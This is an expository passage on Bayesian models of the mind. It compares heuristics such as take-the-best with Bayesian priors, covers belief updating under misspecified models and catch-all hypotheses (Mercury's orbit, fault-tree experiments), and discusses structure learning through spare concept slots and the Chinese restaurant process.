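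Take-the-best requires a second model, which predicts the outcome once for each cue. Its prior penalises any influence of the other cues on that prediction. When the penalty is infinitely strong, each prediction depends on one cue alone, with a weight proportional to 2v − 1. For Dortmund against Düsseldorf, the football cue then gives 0.74, the industrial belt 0.12, the state capital −0.54 and the licence plate −0.50. Following the largest number, regardless of sign, picks Dortmund, as take-the-best does. Adding the numbers picks Düsseldorf, and counting the signs gives a tie.

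Parpart and colleagues obtain take-the-best by adding the instruction to follow the largest number, and tallying by adding the instruction to count signs. So the extreme prior explains why take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues, but not why a person would ignore all the cues but one, since that comes from the added instruction. Their derivation of tallying is more convincing because the equal weights follow from the prior.

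They then tested priors of different strengths on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best every time, whether the model learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. The example of the single weight shows why. With 20 cases, adding one sixth of the estimate to five sixths of the fixed value of 0.5 gives an expected squared error of about 0.0083, compared with 0.01 for the fixed value alone and 0.05 for the estimate alone. Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never best if one can combine it with the right prior.

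The ideal compromise depends on how far 0.5 is from the truth, which the learner doesn't know. Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior by its performance on the test cases, and they took the direction of each cue from the complete data. A person would need some other way to find both. Once the directions were known, regression beat tallying, so some of tallying's earlier success must have come from regression getting directions wrong in small samples.

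### Free Energy Heuristics

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, takes a different route to the same rule. In active inference, an agent acts to minimise a score called expected free energy. Bogdan's agent is uncertain about the state of the world, s, and also about its own precision, τ, which sets how much it should trust its prior and its cues. The benefit of using one more cue, c_k, is

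I(s; c_k | earlier cues) − I(τ; c_k | earlier cues)

where I measures how much the cue is expected to tell the agent about s or τ. What the agent learns about the world counts as a gain, and what it learns about its own precision counts as a cost. The gain shrinks as cues accumulate, but the cost does not. Bogdan's theorem states that if the prior variance of τ is below a threshold, the agent should use every cue, and if it is above the threshold, the agent should stop early. In simulations with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 to 5 as this uncertainty rose.

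Bogdan proves the theorem for a restricted case in which the state s and the cues follow bell curves, a single τ scales the precision of all of them, and the agent treats its beliefs about s and τ as independent. A simpler model with yes-or-no cues is closer to the question about cities. In that model, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings.

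The larger problem is that stopping early is "best" only in the sense that it gives a better expected free energy, which need not mean more correct answers. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead. It is also unclear why learning about τ should count as a loss. In Bogdan's starting formula for free energy, changes of belief about s and about τ both have a plus sign, yet the next step treats the change about s as a gain and the change about τ as a loss. Active inference, as Friston and his colleagues usually formulate it, counts learning about a model's parameters as a gain.

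A second theorem gives a condition under which Bogdan's agent always makes the same choice as a person using take-the-best. Let L be the logarithm of v/(1 − v) for each cue. The choices agree if each cue's L is greater than the sum of the L values of all the weaker cues. Validities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55 meet the condition. The first L, for example, is 2.94, and the other three add up to 1.71. Under this condition the strongest cue outweighs the rest together, so an agent that used every cue would make the same choice, and the proof doesn't depend on stopping early. The German cities do not meet the condition. L is 1.90 for football, but the state capital and the licence plate have L values of 1.21 and 1.10, which add up to 2.31, so the Bayesian sum favoured Düsseldorf.

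Bogdan tested the theory on seven language models released by 2025, treating each step of written reasoning as a cue. Nobody could settle 31 of the questions, such as forecasts of one-off events, so the correct response to these was "cannot be determined". Another 14 questions, about arithmetic and chance, had definite answers. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning at length, for a total of 7,875 responses. Before collecting them, Bogdan registered two conditions for success. The probability that reasoning did more harm on the unanswerable questions than on the others had to exceed 95 per cent, and the estimated loss of accuracy on the unanswerable questions had to exceed six percentage points.

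The results met both conditions. Reasoning lowered accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 77.1 per cent to between 62 and 67 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the other questions by only 1.7 points. The statistical model estimated the loss on the unanswerable questions at 17.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7 to 25.5. The effect was clear in three Qwen models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar but uncertain tendency, Mistral's result was inconclusive, and Phi-3.5 showed the opposite effect. In a planned check that allowed the effect of reasoning to vary between questions, the probability that reasoning did more harm on the unanswerable ones fell to 93.5 per cent, just below the threshold.

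These results show that asking for reasoning made several models less likely to reply that a question has no answer, but they are weak evidence for the theory. "Cannot be determined" was never correct for the questions with definite answers, so any general shift away from that reply would lower accuracy on the unanswerable questions and leave accuracy on the others almost unchanged. Bogdan sorted the questions by type rather than measuring how uncertain the models were about their own precision. Most of the loss in accuracy already appeared when models reasoned in three steps or fewer. Take-the-best requires at least one cue, whereas these models did best with no written reasoning.

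### Reconciliation or absorption?

Bogdan presents the theorems as the end of a thirty-year dispute. Parpart and colleagues come closer to settling part of it, because their simulations explain both why regression does worse than cruder rules in small samples and why a suitable prior would do better still. The two sides still disagree about whether people can know which prior is suitable. Gigerenzer's side doubts they can, except in small worlds, where someone can list all the possibilities in advance.

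Showing that some prior leads to a given heuristic is much less informative. Parpart, Jones and Love write in *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, an earlier summary of their work, that their Bayesian models "subsume heuristics". But in the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the far more general result that, under broad conditions, any decision rule that nobody can improve in one situation without making it worse in another is Bayesian for some prior, or is a limit of Bayesian rules. Finding a prior that produces a sensible heuristic is therefore no evidence that the brain is Bayesian, and critics who complain of flexible priors could fairly cite it as another example.

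An infinitely strong prior is also a strange thing to believe, because it can never change, like the prior of zero that the woman on the stairs gave to cooling timber. A strong but finite prior makes the testable prediction that people will begin by treating the cues almost equally and gradually give more weight to the better ones as they gain experience. Someone who always tallies would keep weighting them equally. The shift that Rieskamp and Otto found could come from such gradual learning or from switching between fixed rules. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to track each person's weights over many trials.

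Until someone does this, the equivalence supports at most the behavioural claim. A person using take-the-best has to remember an order of cues and some facts about cities, but doesn't need a prior, a likelihood or a posterior. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses such rules or something closer to their intermediate models, which a simple rule might only resemble.

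## Mercury's orbit and a car that will not start: hypotheses nobody listed

Take-the-best and Bayes' rule are both ways to choose among answers that someone has already listed. This is fine when the question is which of two cities is larger, but in many real problems the true answer is missing from the list. Bayes' rule then cannot find it, just as no number of creaks could make the woman lying awake suspect the cooling timber, because it was not among the explanations she had considered.

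### A coin and the wrong list

Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.9, and gives each a prior of 0.5. In 100 tosses the coin lands heads 60 times. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0.4 is

(0.4/0.9)^60 × (0.6/0.1)^40 ≈ 9.9 × 10⁹

After 60 heads and 40 tails, the learner therefore favours 0.4 over 0.9 by about ten billion to one, because each head multiplies the odds on 0.9 by only 2.25, while each tail multiplies the odds on 0.4 by 6.

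The odds correctly measure how much better 0.4 fits the tosses than 0.9 does, but 0.4 still fits them badly. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads would give 60 or more heads in only about one in 24,000 sets of 100 tosses. If the learner had given 0.6 a prior of just 0.001 and split the rest equally between 0.4 and 0.9, the posterior probability of 0.6 would have been 87 per cent.

One repair is to spread the prior evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. The posterior mean is then 61/102, or 0.598, which is very close to the truth. But under every hypothesis in this larger space, the chance is still the same on every toss. The space leaves out a coin that wears unevenly, or a conjuror who swaps coins halfway through.

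### The closest hypothesis on the list

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk studied what happens to a posterior when every hypothesis in the model is false. Under suitable conditions, belief settles on the listed hypothesis that is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis that puts it at q, the divergence is

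D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how far the hypothesis's log-likelihood falls below the truth's on an average toss. With p = 0.6 and natural logarithms, it is 0.081 for the hypothesis 0.4 and 0.311 for the hypothesis 0.9. The difference is 0.230 per toss, or 23 over 100 tosses, which gives a likelihood ratio of e²³, about ten billion, in favor of 0.4. Another 100 tosses like these would square that ratio, so the learner's confidence in 0.4 over 0.9 grows exponentially even though neither hypothesis is true.

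The closest hypothesis in this sense need not be the nearest number. If the true chance of heads is 0.9 and the list contains 0.75 and 0.99, belief settles on 0.75, even though 0.99 is nearer to 0.9. A learner who believes 0.99 expects one tail in 100 tosses but typically gets ten, and the extra tails count heavily against 0.99. With 90 heads in 100 tosses, the odds favor 0.75 by about 1,300 to one.

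If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the list contains only 0.25 and 0.75 as probabilities of heads. Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses is ordinary for a fair coin, but it gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to one, in favour of 0.75. If tails later lead by ten, the odds will favour 0.25 by the same amount.

When the list of hypotheses is short and the tosses are independent, the law of large numbers is enough to prove that belief settles on a single closest hypothesis. This is harder to prove for richer models. *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, 2021) points to several theorems about learning from a wrong model, but notes that they need much stronger conditions than the theorems for a correct one. So a learner with a complicated model and no true hypothesis can't count on reaching even the best of the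 false ones.

Statisticians call a model that leaves out the truth misspecified. Li (2023), in *A General Space of Belief Updates for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Networks*, regards misspecification as almost inevitable for agents in the natural world, and stresses that an error in one part of a network spreads to the rest. For example, three creaks from cooling timber would leave the woman who has not thought of that cause 84 per cent sure of an intruder. If her model also includes whether burglars are working the street, the creaks would make her think that more likely too, and she might start to worry about her neighbours' houses.

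Li proposes cutting the flow of information, so that the agent updates the parts of the model it trusts before the parts it suspects. This could keep her beliefs about the stairs from distorting her beliefs about the street. Li also sketches an algorithm for choosing where to cut, but it only chooses among ways of updating a given network, so it would limit the damage from the missing cause but not add that cause to the network.

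### Mercury's orbit

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory allowed. Later measurements put the excess at 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers suggested an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, or a cloud of smaller bodies, or a slightly different law of gravity. Vulcan was a reasonable guess, because in 1846 Le Verrier had predicted the position of Neptune from similar oddities in the orbit of Uranus. But in November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, accounted for the 43 seconds without any extra matter.

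A Bayesian astronomer in 1860 would have divided the probability among the explanations then available for Mercury's orbit. Better observations could have shifted probability among these explanations, but not to general relativity, which nobody had conceived. When the theory arrived, the astronomer would have had to give it a prior by taking probability from the existing explanations. Bayes' rule does not cover this step. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories, and John Earman discussed it at length in his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*.

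Clark Glymour had drawn attention to a related puzzle in 1980. By 1915 astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years, so their probability for the evidence, P(E), was already 1. The likelihood P(E | H) must then be 1 as well, and Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

On this calculation, Mercury's orbit gave no support to general relativity, although physicists considered it some of the best evidence they had. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, replies that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. The natural repair is to calculate how probable each theory makes the orbit, ignoring that the orbit is already known. General relativity makes 43 seconds almost certain, while Newton's theory with only the known planets makes it very improbable.

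That seems a good answer to the puzzle about old evidence, but it assumes that general relativity is already on the list of hypotheses. Evidence, old or new, cannot raise a theory's probability until the theory has one, so Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) argue in *New theory about old evidence* that new theories are the more basic problem.

### Why "something else" has no likelihood

One way to leave room for unknown theories is to end the list with "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended this in a discussion published in 1962 and partly reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015). The statistician George Barnard had objected that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of hypotheses, which nobody can ever write. Savage answered that the catch-all always completes the list and that its probability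 is usually very small.

Barnard replied by asking how likely a penny is to land heads given "something else". Nobody can say, and without that number we can't apply Bayes' rule. To see how much the number matters, suppose the learner gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and splits the rest between a 0.4 and a 0.9 chance of heads. The table shows three things "something else" might mean, and the catch-all's posterior under each after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

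| What "something else" means | Probability of 60 heads in 100 | Posterior of "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| The coin has two heads | 0 | 0% |
| Any fixed chance of heads from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.0099 | 89% |
| A machine makes exactly 60 of every 100 tosses land heads | 1 | 99.9% |

The posterior ranges from zero to near certainty across the rows, even though the data and the prior are the same in each. To calculate it, a learner must first decide what "something else" means, and then that hypothesis is no longer a catch-all.

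Dennis Lindley, another leading Bayesian, thought this was a red herring. In his view, a posterior describes only the hypotheses that people have suggested, on the condition that nothing new turns up. He was content to leave a probability of ε for everything else and add any new hypothesis when someone thought of it. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance". He also objected that conditional probabilities from different lists are not comparable. If two experimenters each give their own penny a one-in-three chance of being unbiased, but one has considered three alternatives and the other ten, they have no reason to act alike.

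In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher Wesley Salmon explained why more thought will not determine how likely the evidence is under the catch-all hypothesis. The catch-all says that some unlisted hypothesis is true, and these include hypotheses that future scientists will discover. Some would make the evidence certain and others would rule it out, so to average over them, one would have to guess how science will develop.

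Salmon's way round the problem is to compare two listed theories and leave the catch-all out. Both posteriors have the same denominator, so it cancels:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

This works, and scientists often have to choose between two theories. But the same calculation gave ten billion to one in favour of the wrong coin. Salmon himself describes a similar case from the 1830s, when the physicist David Brewster knew that neither the wave nor the particle theory of light could explain the sharp dark lines in sunlight that had passed through certain gases. A ratio between the two theories could not show that both had this problem. With hindsight, as Salmon remarks, the catch-all looked very strong, and the explanation of the lines helped to overthrow classical physics.

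Philosophers and statisticians disagree even about the rough size of the catch-all's prior. Savage thought it was usually very small. Salmon reports that the philosopher Abner Shimony advised the opposite. Shimony held that experience shows science to be hard, so the explicit theories should get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. His advice seems better for fundamental physics, where the successful theory has often been one that nobody had yet conceived. Savage's advice is more sensible for a coin from someone's pocket.

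### A car that will not start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein measured how much probability ordinary people keep for causes that are not listed, in an experiment they later described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They used a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble and mischief), each with its own list of causes, and a seventh for all other problems.

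Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group of 93 saw the full tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees missing three main branches. The instructions warned everyone that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Removing a branch from the diagram does not make that cause of car failure any less common, so people who see a pruned tree should add the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems". The experimenters also tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one.

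| Who | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The middle column comes from the full tree. Students who saw it gave 39 per cent to starting, ignition and mischief together and 7.8 per cent to "other", a total of 46.8. Only about 6 of those 39 points, roughly a sixth, moved to "other" in the first pruned tree. In the second pruned tree, about 28 per cent of the missing probability moved to "other", and among the mechanics about 41 per cent did. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved a larger share, but the groups were small and the mechanics still failed to move more than half of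 the probability they should have.

The first group of students spread the rest over the branches they could see, and hardly changed the proportions between them. They attributed 1.37 times as many failures to the battery as to the fuel system with the full tree, and 1.40 times as many with the pruned tree. Their answer was close to one that Lindley would accept as conditional on the list, but they had been asked about all starting failures. The pattern was less clear in the other two groups. A second study repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

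*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted 2012) reports that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found that experienced hospitality managers also neglected missing branches.

People may give "other" a small share for reasons besides forgetfulness. They may sensibly trust that the expert who drew the tree included everything important. Or they may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty starter motor under "battery". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations by varying the credibility of the tree's source, asking people to think of causes, and asking them to sort causes into branches. Credibility made no difference. Uncertainty about where causes belonged explained part of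 the effect, but much of it came from people failing to think of causes. The search models that account for people's judgements about causes of death would predict this, because a short search tends to stay near the examples already named.

So this experiment mostly measures how people treat hypotheses that they know but do not recall, such as ignition trouble. There is no reason to think that people allow more for theories that nobody has yet conceived. Engineers also overlook possibilities. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems so that one could replace another. The cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

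### Small worlds

Savage himself did not think anyone could list every possibility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he conceded that people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess by considering everything that might happen. He proposed applying his theory to small worlds, simplified problems that keep only the few distinctions that matter to the decision. In a large world, some relevant possibilities are unknown.

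This reply depends on people being able to tell when a problem is small. Savage told Barnard that a list with a catch-all works well enough if the person using it honestly considers the catch-all unlikely. The learner with the coin could have sincerely believed that before the first toss, and nothing in the posterior would have corrected the mistake. The same mistake is easy to miss in Savage's own example, the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Someone who asks for it is considering only the temperatures at which the metal might melt, but it might instead turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' rule would still give a neat distribution over temperatures, because every hypothesis on the list assumes that californium has a melting point.

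The answer can also depend on how someone divides up the small world. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes a 2003 finding by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather may start with a probability of one half that Sunday will be the hottest day, because it either will be or it won't. A different wording of the question can bring all seven days to mind, making one seventh the natural starting point. Both priors are defensible given that ignorance, and Bayes' rule gives no way to choose between them.

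This matters because much of the evidence for the Bayesian brain comes from small worlds that an experimenter has built. For the mice, the pattern was always on the left or the right. The observers who saw and felt a ridge had to estimate only its height. Both experiments tested how a brain weighs a few possibilities, not how it came to consider them. The size–weight illusion is closer to the open-ended case, since Peters and colleagues could explain it only after adding hypotheses about density that earlier modellers had left out. But the modellers added these hypotheses themselves, so their work doesn't show how a brain would come up with them. A defender can fairly say that evolution and experience have given the visual system a good list of hypotheses for ordinary scenes. That makes Savage's reply more convincing for perception than for science or diagnosis, where new possibilities keep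 turning up.

### Rules for growing awareness

Another reply accepts that lists are incomplete and adds a rule for extending them. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013 under the name "reverse Bayesianism". When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should give up probability in proportion, so that for any two old hypotheses A and B

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

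Wenmackers and Romeijn build a similar rule into Bayesian inference and illustrate it with a food inspector. She orders five dishes and checks each for salmonella with a test strip. She considers two hypotheses about the kitchen. If it takes proper precautions, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, and if it does not, the chance is 20 per cent. All five strips are positive. The likelihoods are 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so with equal priors she now considers the kitchen over three million times more likely to be careless than careful.

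But even a careless kitchen would rarely produce five infected dishes in a row, so she thinks of a third hypothesis, that the strips were contaminated and would have been positive whatever she tested, which would make the probability of these results 1. If she now goes back and gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contamination has a posterior of 99.97 per cent. If she gives it a prior of only 1 per cent, its posterior is still 98 per cent. She hasn't ordered another dish, so old evidence has confirmed a new hypothesis, much as Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity.

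In this scheme the new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all. Earman had worried that each new theory would leave less prior probability for later ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never assigning the catch-all a number. They write its prior as τ and its likelihood as x(E), and carry both through the calculation as unknowns. The posterior of any listed hypothesis then contains unknowns too, and only ratios between listed hypotheses have definite values. The inspector needs to know how probable carelessness is to decide whether to close the restaurant, but before she thought of the strips she could say only that it was three million times more probable than care.

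The ratio rule itself has a more serious problem. In 2021 the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued that rationality does not always require it, because a new possibility can change what the old evidence means. In one of their examples, a man has seen his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, although he had considered both from the start.

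The food inspector's case has the same structure. If the strips were contaminated, their results are not evidence about the kitchen, so her odds that it is careless should fall from over three million to one back to roughly even. The rule holds only if her old hypotheses were "careless kitchen with working strips" and "careful kitchen with working strips", because the ratio of their probabilities does stay the same. But she had never thought about whether the strips worked, so she had no reason to describe her hypotheses that way. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that when awareness grows, there is no clear boundary between old beliefs and new ones, and so no general rule for leaving the old ones unchanged.

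This leaves Bayesians with sensible advice for many cases but no rule that covers them all. A theory of the brain must also explain how people come up with new hypotheses, and Wenmackers and Romeijn say explicitly that the decision to introduce a new theory lies outside their model. The rules describe how to include contaminated strips among the hypotheses after the inspector has thought of them, but psychology has to explain how she thought of them.

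### Checking the model

The inspector became suspicious because the results were improbable under every hypothesis she had. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi turned this kind of check into a method in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013). They recommend that statisticians use Bayes' rule to fit a model, then simulate new data from it and compare them with the real data. If the two look very different, the statistician should change the model. Bruinsma and colleagues adopt the same view and say it cured the insomnia mentioned in their title.

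A learner who is almost certain that the first coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads can simulate many sets of 100 tosses. These average 40 heads and mostly fall between 30 and 50, but the real set had 60. The comparison shows that the hypothesis fits the data poorly, which the posterior odds of ten billion to one did not show.

A check can only catch the faults it is designed to detect. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 100 tosses. A learner who assumes that the chance of heads is fixed but unknown will settle on 0.5, and data sets simulated with that value will contain about 50 heads, as the real one does. The fault appears only if the learner counts how often the result changes from one toss to the next. It changes 99 times in the real data, against an average of 49.5 for a fair coin. The people most likely to think of counting the changes are those who already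 suspect a pattern.

Revising a model to fit the data that exposed its flaws is also risky. After 60 heads, a statistician can easily add the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.6, which fits well. The hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence fits even better, but it is useless for predicting the next toss. Bruinsma and colleagues warn about using the same data twice in this way, and a careful statistician would test the revised model on new tosses.

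Gelman and Shalizi do not regard these checks as applications of Bayes' rule. They see them as closer to the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science, in which people make bold conjectures and try to refute them. The brain might well work similarly. According to predictive processing, it already has a signal, prediction error, that could show when a whole model is failing as well as when a belief within it needs adjusting. But a defender of the Bayesian brain who accepts this gives up the claim that Bayesian inference is the whole of learning. The brain would be Bayesian while it worked within a model, but would need some other process to decide when to abandon the model and what to try next.

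By 1859, astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory. They spent the next 56 years looking for unseen planets and dust and adjusting Newton's law, but the hypothesis that finally worked required a new theory of space and time. Most models of the brain have a fixed set of concepts and no process that could produce such a theory.

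## Ducks, geese and ostriches: learning a concept the model lacks

General relativity is an extreme case of a missing hypothesis. Children meet milder cases all the time, because every kind of animal, tool or food is new to them at first. In predictive processing, learning usually means adjusting the probabilities in a generative model whose variables stay the same. Structure learning changes which variables and connections the model has, and a theory meant to explain all learning has to include it.

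### Eight slots for eight animals

In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (2020), Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues proposed that the brain has unused capacity that new concepts can fill. Their simulated learner sees eight species of animal, one for each combination of large or small, grey or colourful, and wings or gills. A small colourful animal with wings, for example, is a parakeet. The learner has eight slots for concepts. A filled slot predicts particular features, while a spare slot predicts all features about equally.

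Suppose the learner knows every species except the sturgeon, and each known concept predicts each of its own features with probability 0.95. The whale shark, the minnow and the hawk each differ from a sturgeon in one feature, so each of these concepts gives a sturgeon a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045. The spare slot gives it 0.5³, or 0.125. If all eight slots have equal priors, the spare slot has a posterior of 47 per cent and its three nearest rivals have 17 per cent each. The learner's best single explanation is therefore that the animal is something new, so it adds the animal's features to the spare slot's counts. If the slot began with an imaginary count of one for each possible feature and got full credit for this sighting, it would now predict each feature of a sturgeon with probability 2/3. The likelihood it gives the next sturgeon would rise from 0.125 to 0.30.

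Nobody tells the learner which animal it is looking at. Smith and colleagues ran each simulation eight times, with 2,000 sightings per run, and then tested how well the learner identified the animals.

| What the learner had to learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One species | 100% |
| Two species | 98.75% on average |
| All four birds | 92.5–98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| All eight species, already knowing birds from fish | 93–98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
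| All eight species, starting from nothing | 81.2% on average |

The learner also avoided filling slots needlessly. Its spare slot stayed empty through 80 sightings of the seven species it knew, and began to fill only when hawks appeared.

In the two poor runs with birds, the learner merged two species. In one, it classified most parrots as hawks because it had learned only that there are large birds. The arithmetic above suggests why this can happen. If a concept predicts each of its features with a probability of only 0.8, it gives an animal that differs in one feature a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128. That is slightly more than the spare slot's 0.125, so the learner can assign a similar species to a vague concept before it uses the spare slot.

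If the brain works this way, it should contain unused columns of neurons available for new concepts. Smith and colleagues know of no direct evidence for such columns, but they point to "silent" synapses, which can last into adulthood and become active only when new learning requires them. In *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (2022), Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues later simulated concept learning in a deeper, hierarchical model.

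### Gucks and ostriches

Smith and colleagues call the process "effective" expansion because the number of slots never changes. *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* (Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues, 2022) objects that this is not structure learning, because moving a hypothesis from the spare list to the active list only relabels it, and the rest is ordinary Bayesian updating in a fixed space. The paper also proves that a learner with a fixed space must fail in one of two ways.

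Rutar and colleagues say that a hypothesis represents a category if it is the most probable hypothesis for every member of that category. A child who thinks that ducks and geese are the same kind of bird, a "guck", has one hypothesis that represents two categories. They call this category conflation. The other failure is cognitive blindness, in which no hypothesis represents a category. Someone who knows only flamingos, geese and swans might take an ostrich for any of the three, depending on the distance, the light and whether only the neck is visible. No single hypothesis is the most probable every time, so none represents ostriches.

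The proof assumes that the world contains more categories than the learner has hypotheses. If a category has no hypothesis, the learner is blind to it. If every category has one, at least two categories must share a hypothesis, and the learner conflates them. Rutar and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that new categories keep appearing. Nobody had a concept of a neutrino before 1930 or of a bitcoin before 2009, and evolution could not have provided a hypothesis for each.

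The proof is valid, but it applies to any finite brain, so it cannot show that people learn in some other way. Rutar and colleagues accept that people conflate and overlook categories, but argue that they don't stay stuck, since the child eventually separates ducks from geese and an explorer who meets an ostrich forms a new category. But a learner with spare slots isn't stuck either until the slots run out, and Smith and colleagues think the limit in a real brain could be extremely high. Someone who learned ten concepts a day for 80 years would need 292,000 slots. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million joint states, so a brain could plausibly have enough slots.

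The learner's features may therefore be a more serious limitation than a shortage of slots. The learner that mistook parrots for hawks had as many slots as there were species. A learner whose slots can hold only combinations of size, colour and wings or gills will never form the concept of a bacterium, however many slots it has. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed both the features and the number of slots beforehand, and that later work must explain how a brain learns them.

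### Ten ways to change a model

Rutar and colleagues list ten minimal changes that would turn one Bayesian network into another, and give an everyday example of each.

| | A variable | A connection | A value of a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | A child learns that bacteria exist | Students learn that unstable air causes thunder | A headmaster learns that a fist bump is a greeting |
| Remove | A child stops believing in Santa Claus | Someone decides that watering has no effect on the colour of aloe vera | A wrongly learned word fades from disuse |
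| Merge | Physicists discover that temperature and energy are the same | – | Someone decides that two sounds are both "r" |
| Split | Psychologists separate sex from gender | – | A culture adopts the distinction between blue and green |

(The physics is imprecise, since temperature and energy are different quantities, but the kind of change is clear.) Smith's learner comes closest to adding a value, because a new species is a new value of the variable "animal".

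When two values are merged, the new value's prior is the sum of their priors, and its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by those priors. Suppose that 60 per cent of the birds on a pond are ducks and 40 per cent are geese, and that a duck honks with probability 0.1 and a goose with probability 0.9. A guck, the merged value for ducks and geese, then honks with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.42.

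Splitting gucks into ducks and geese is harder, because an equal mix of birds that honk with probabilities 0.04 and 0.8 would also give an overall probability of 0.42. The child has to notice that some features go together. If all the geese are large and all the ducks are small, 36 per cent of gucks are both large and honking. A child who thought that size and honking were unrelated would expect only 17 per cent. As with the coin that alternated between heads and tails, she would notice the mismatch only if she thought to look for it.

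For each change, Rutar and colleagues suggest a condition that might trigger it. For example, a value might be split when its members vary too much. They stress that the real conditions are unknown, so they have described what a theory of structure learning should explain but have not yet provided one.

### A restaurant with endless tables

Some Bayesian models already let the number of categories grow. Statisticians call them nonparametric, and the best-known example is the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with endless tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. The customers stand for observations and the tables for categories. After n observations, of which n_k belong to category k, the next one has these probabilities:

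P(category k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new category) = α / (n + α)

The number α determines how readily the learner starts a new category.

The rule follows from taking the idea of spare slots to its limit. Suppose there are K slots and each starts with an imaginary count of α/K. The probability that the next observation belongs to a slot with n_k observations is then

(n_k + α/K) / (n + α)

With two slots, this is the same adjustment that the Bayesian sampler makes to a small sample. As K grows, α/K shrinks towards zero, so the probability of an occupied slot approaches n_k/(n + α). Each empty slot has almost no probability, but there are nearly K of them, and their total approaches α/(n + α). The restaurant process therefore amounts to having infinitely many spare slots. The pigeonhole proof no longer applies, because the world cannot contain more categories than the learner has hypotheses.

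With α = 1, a child who has seen six ducks and three geese gives the next bird a probability of 0.6 of being a duck, 0.3 of being a goose and 0.1 of being something new. The bird turns out to be over two metres tall. Suppose the probability of such a height is 0.0001 for a duck, 0.001 for a goose and 0.02 for a new kind of bird, averaged over all the kinds the child can imagine. The posterior probability that the bird is a new kind is then 85 per cent.

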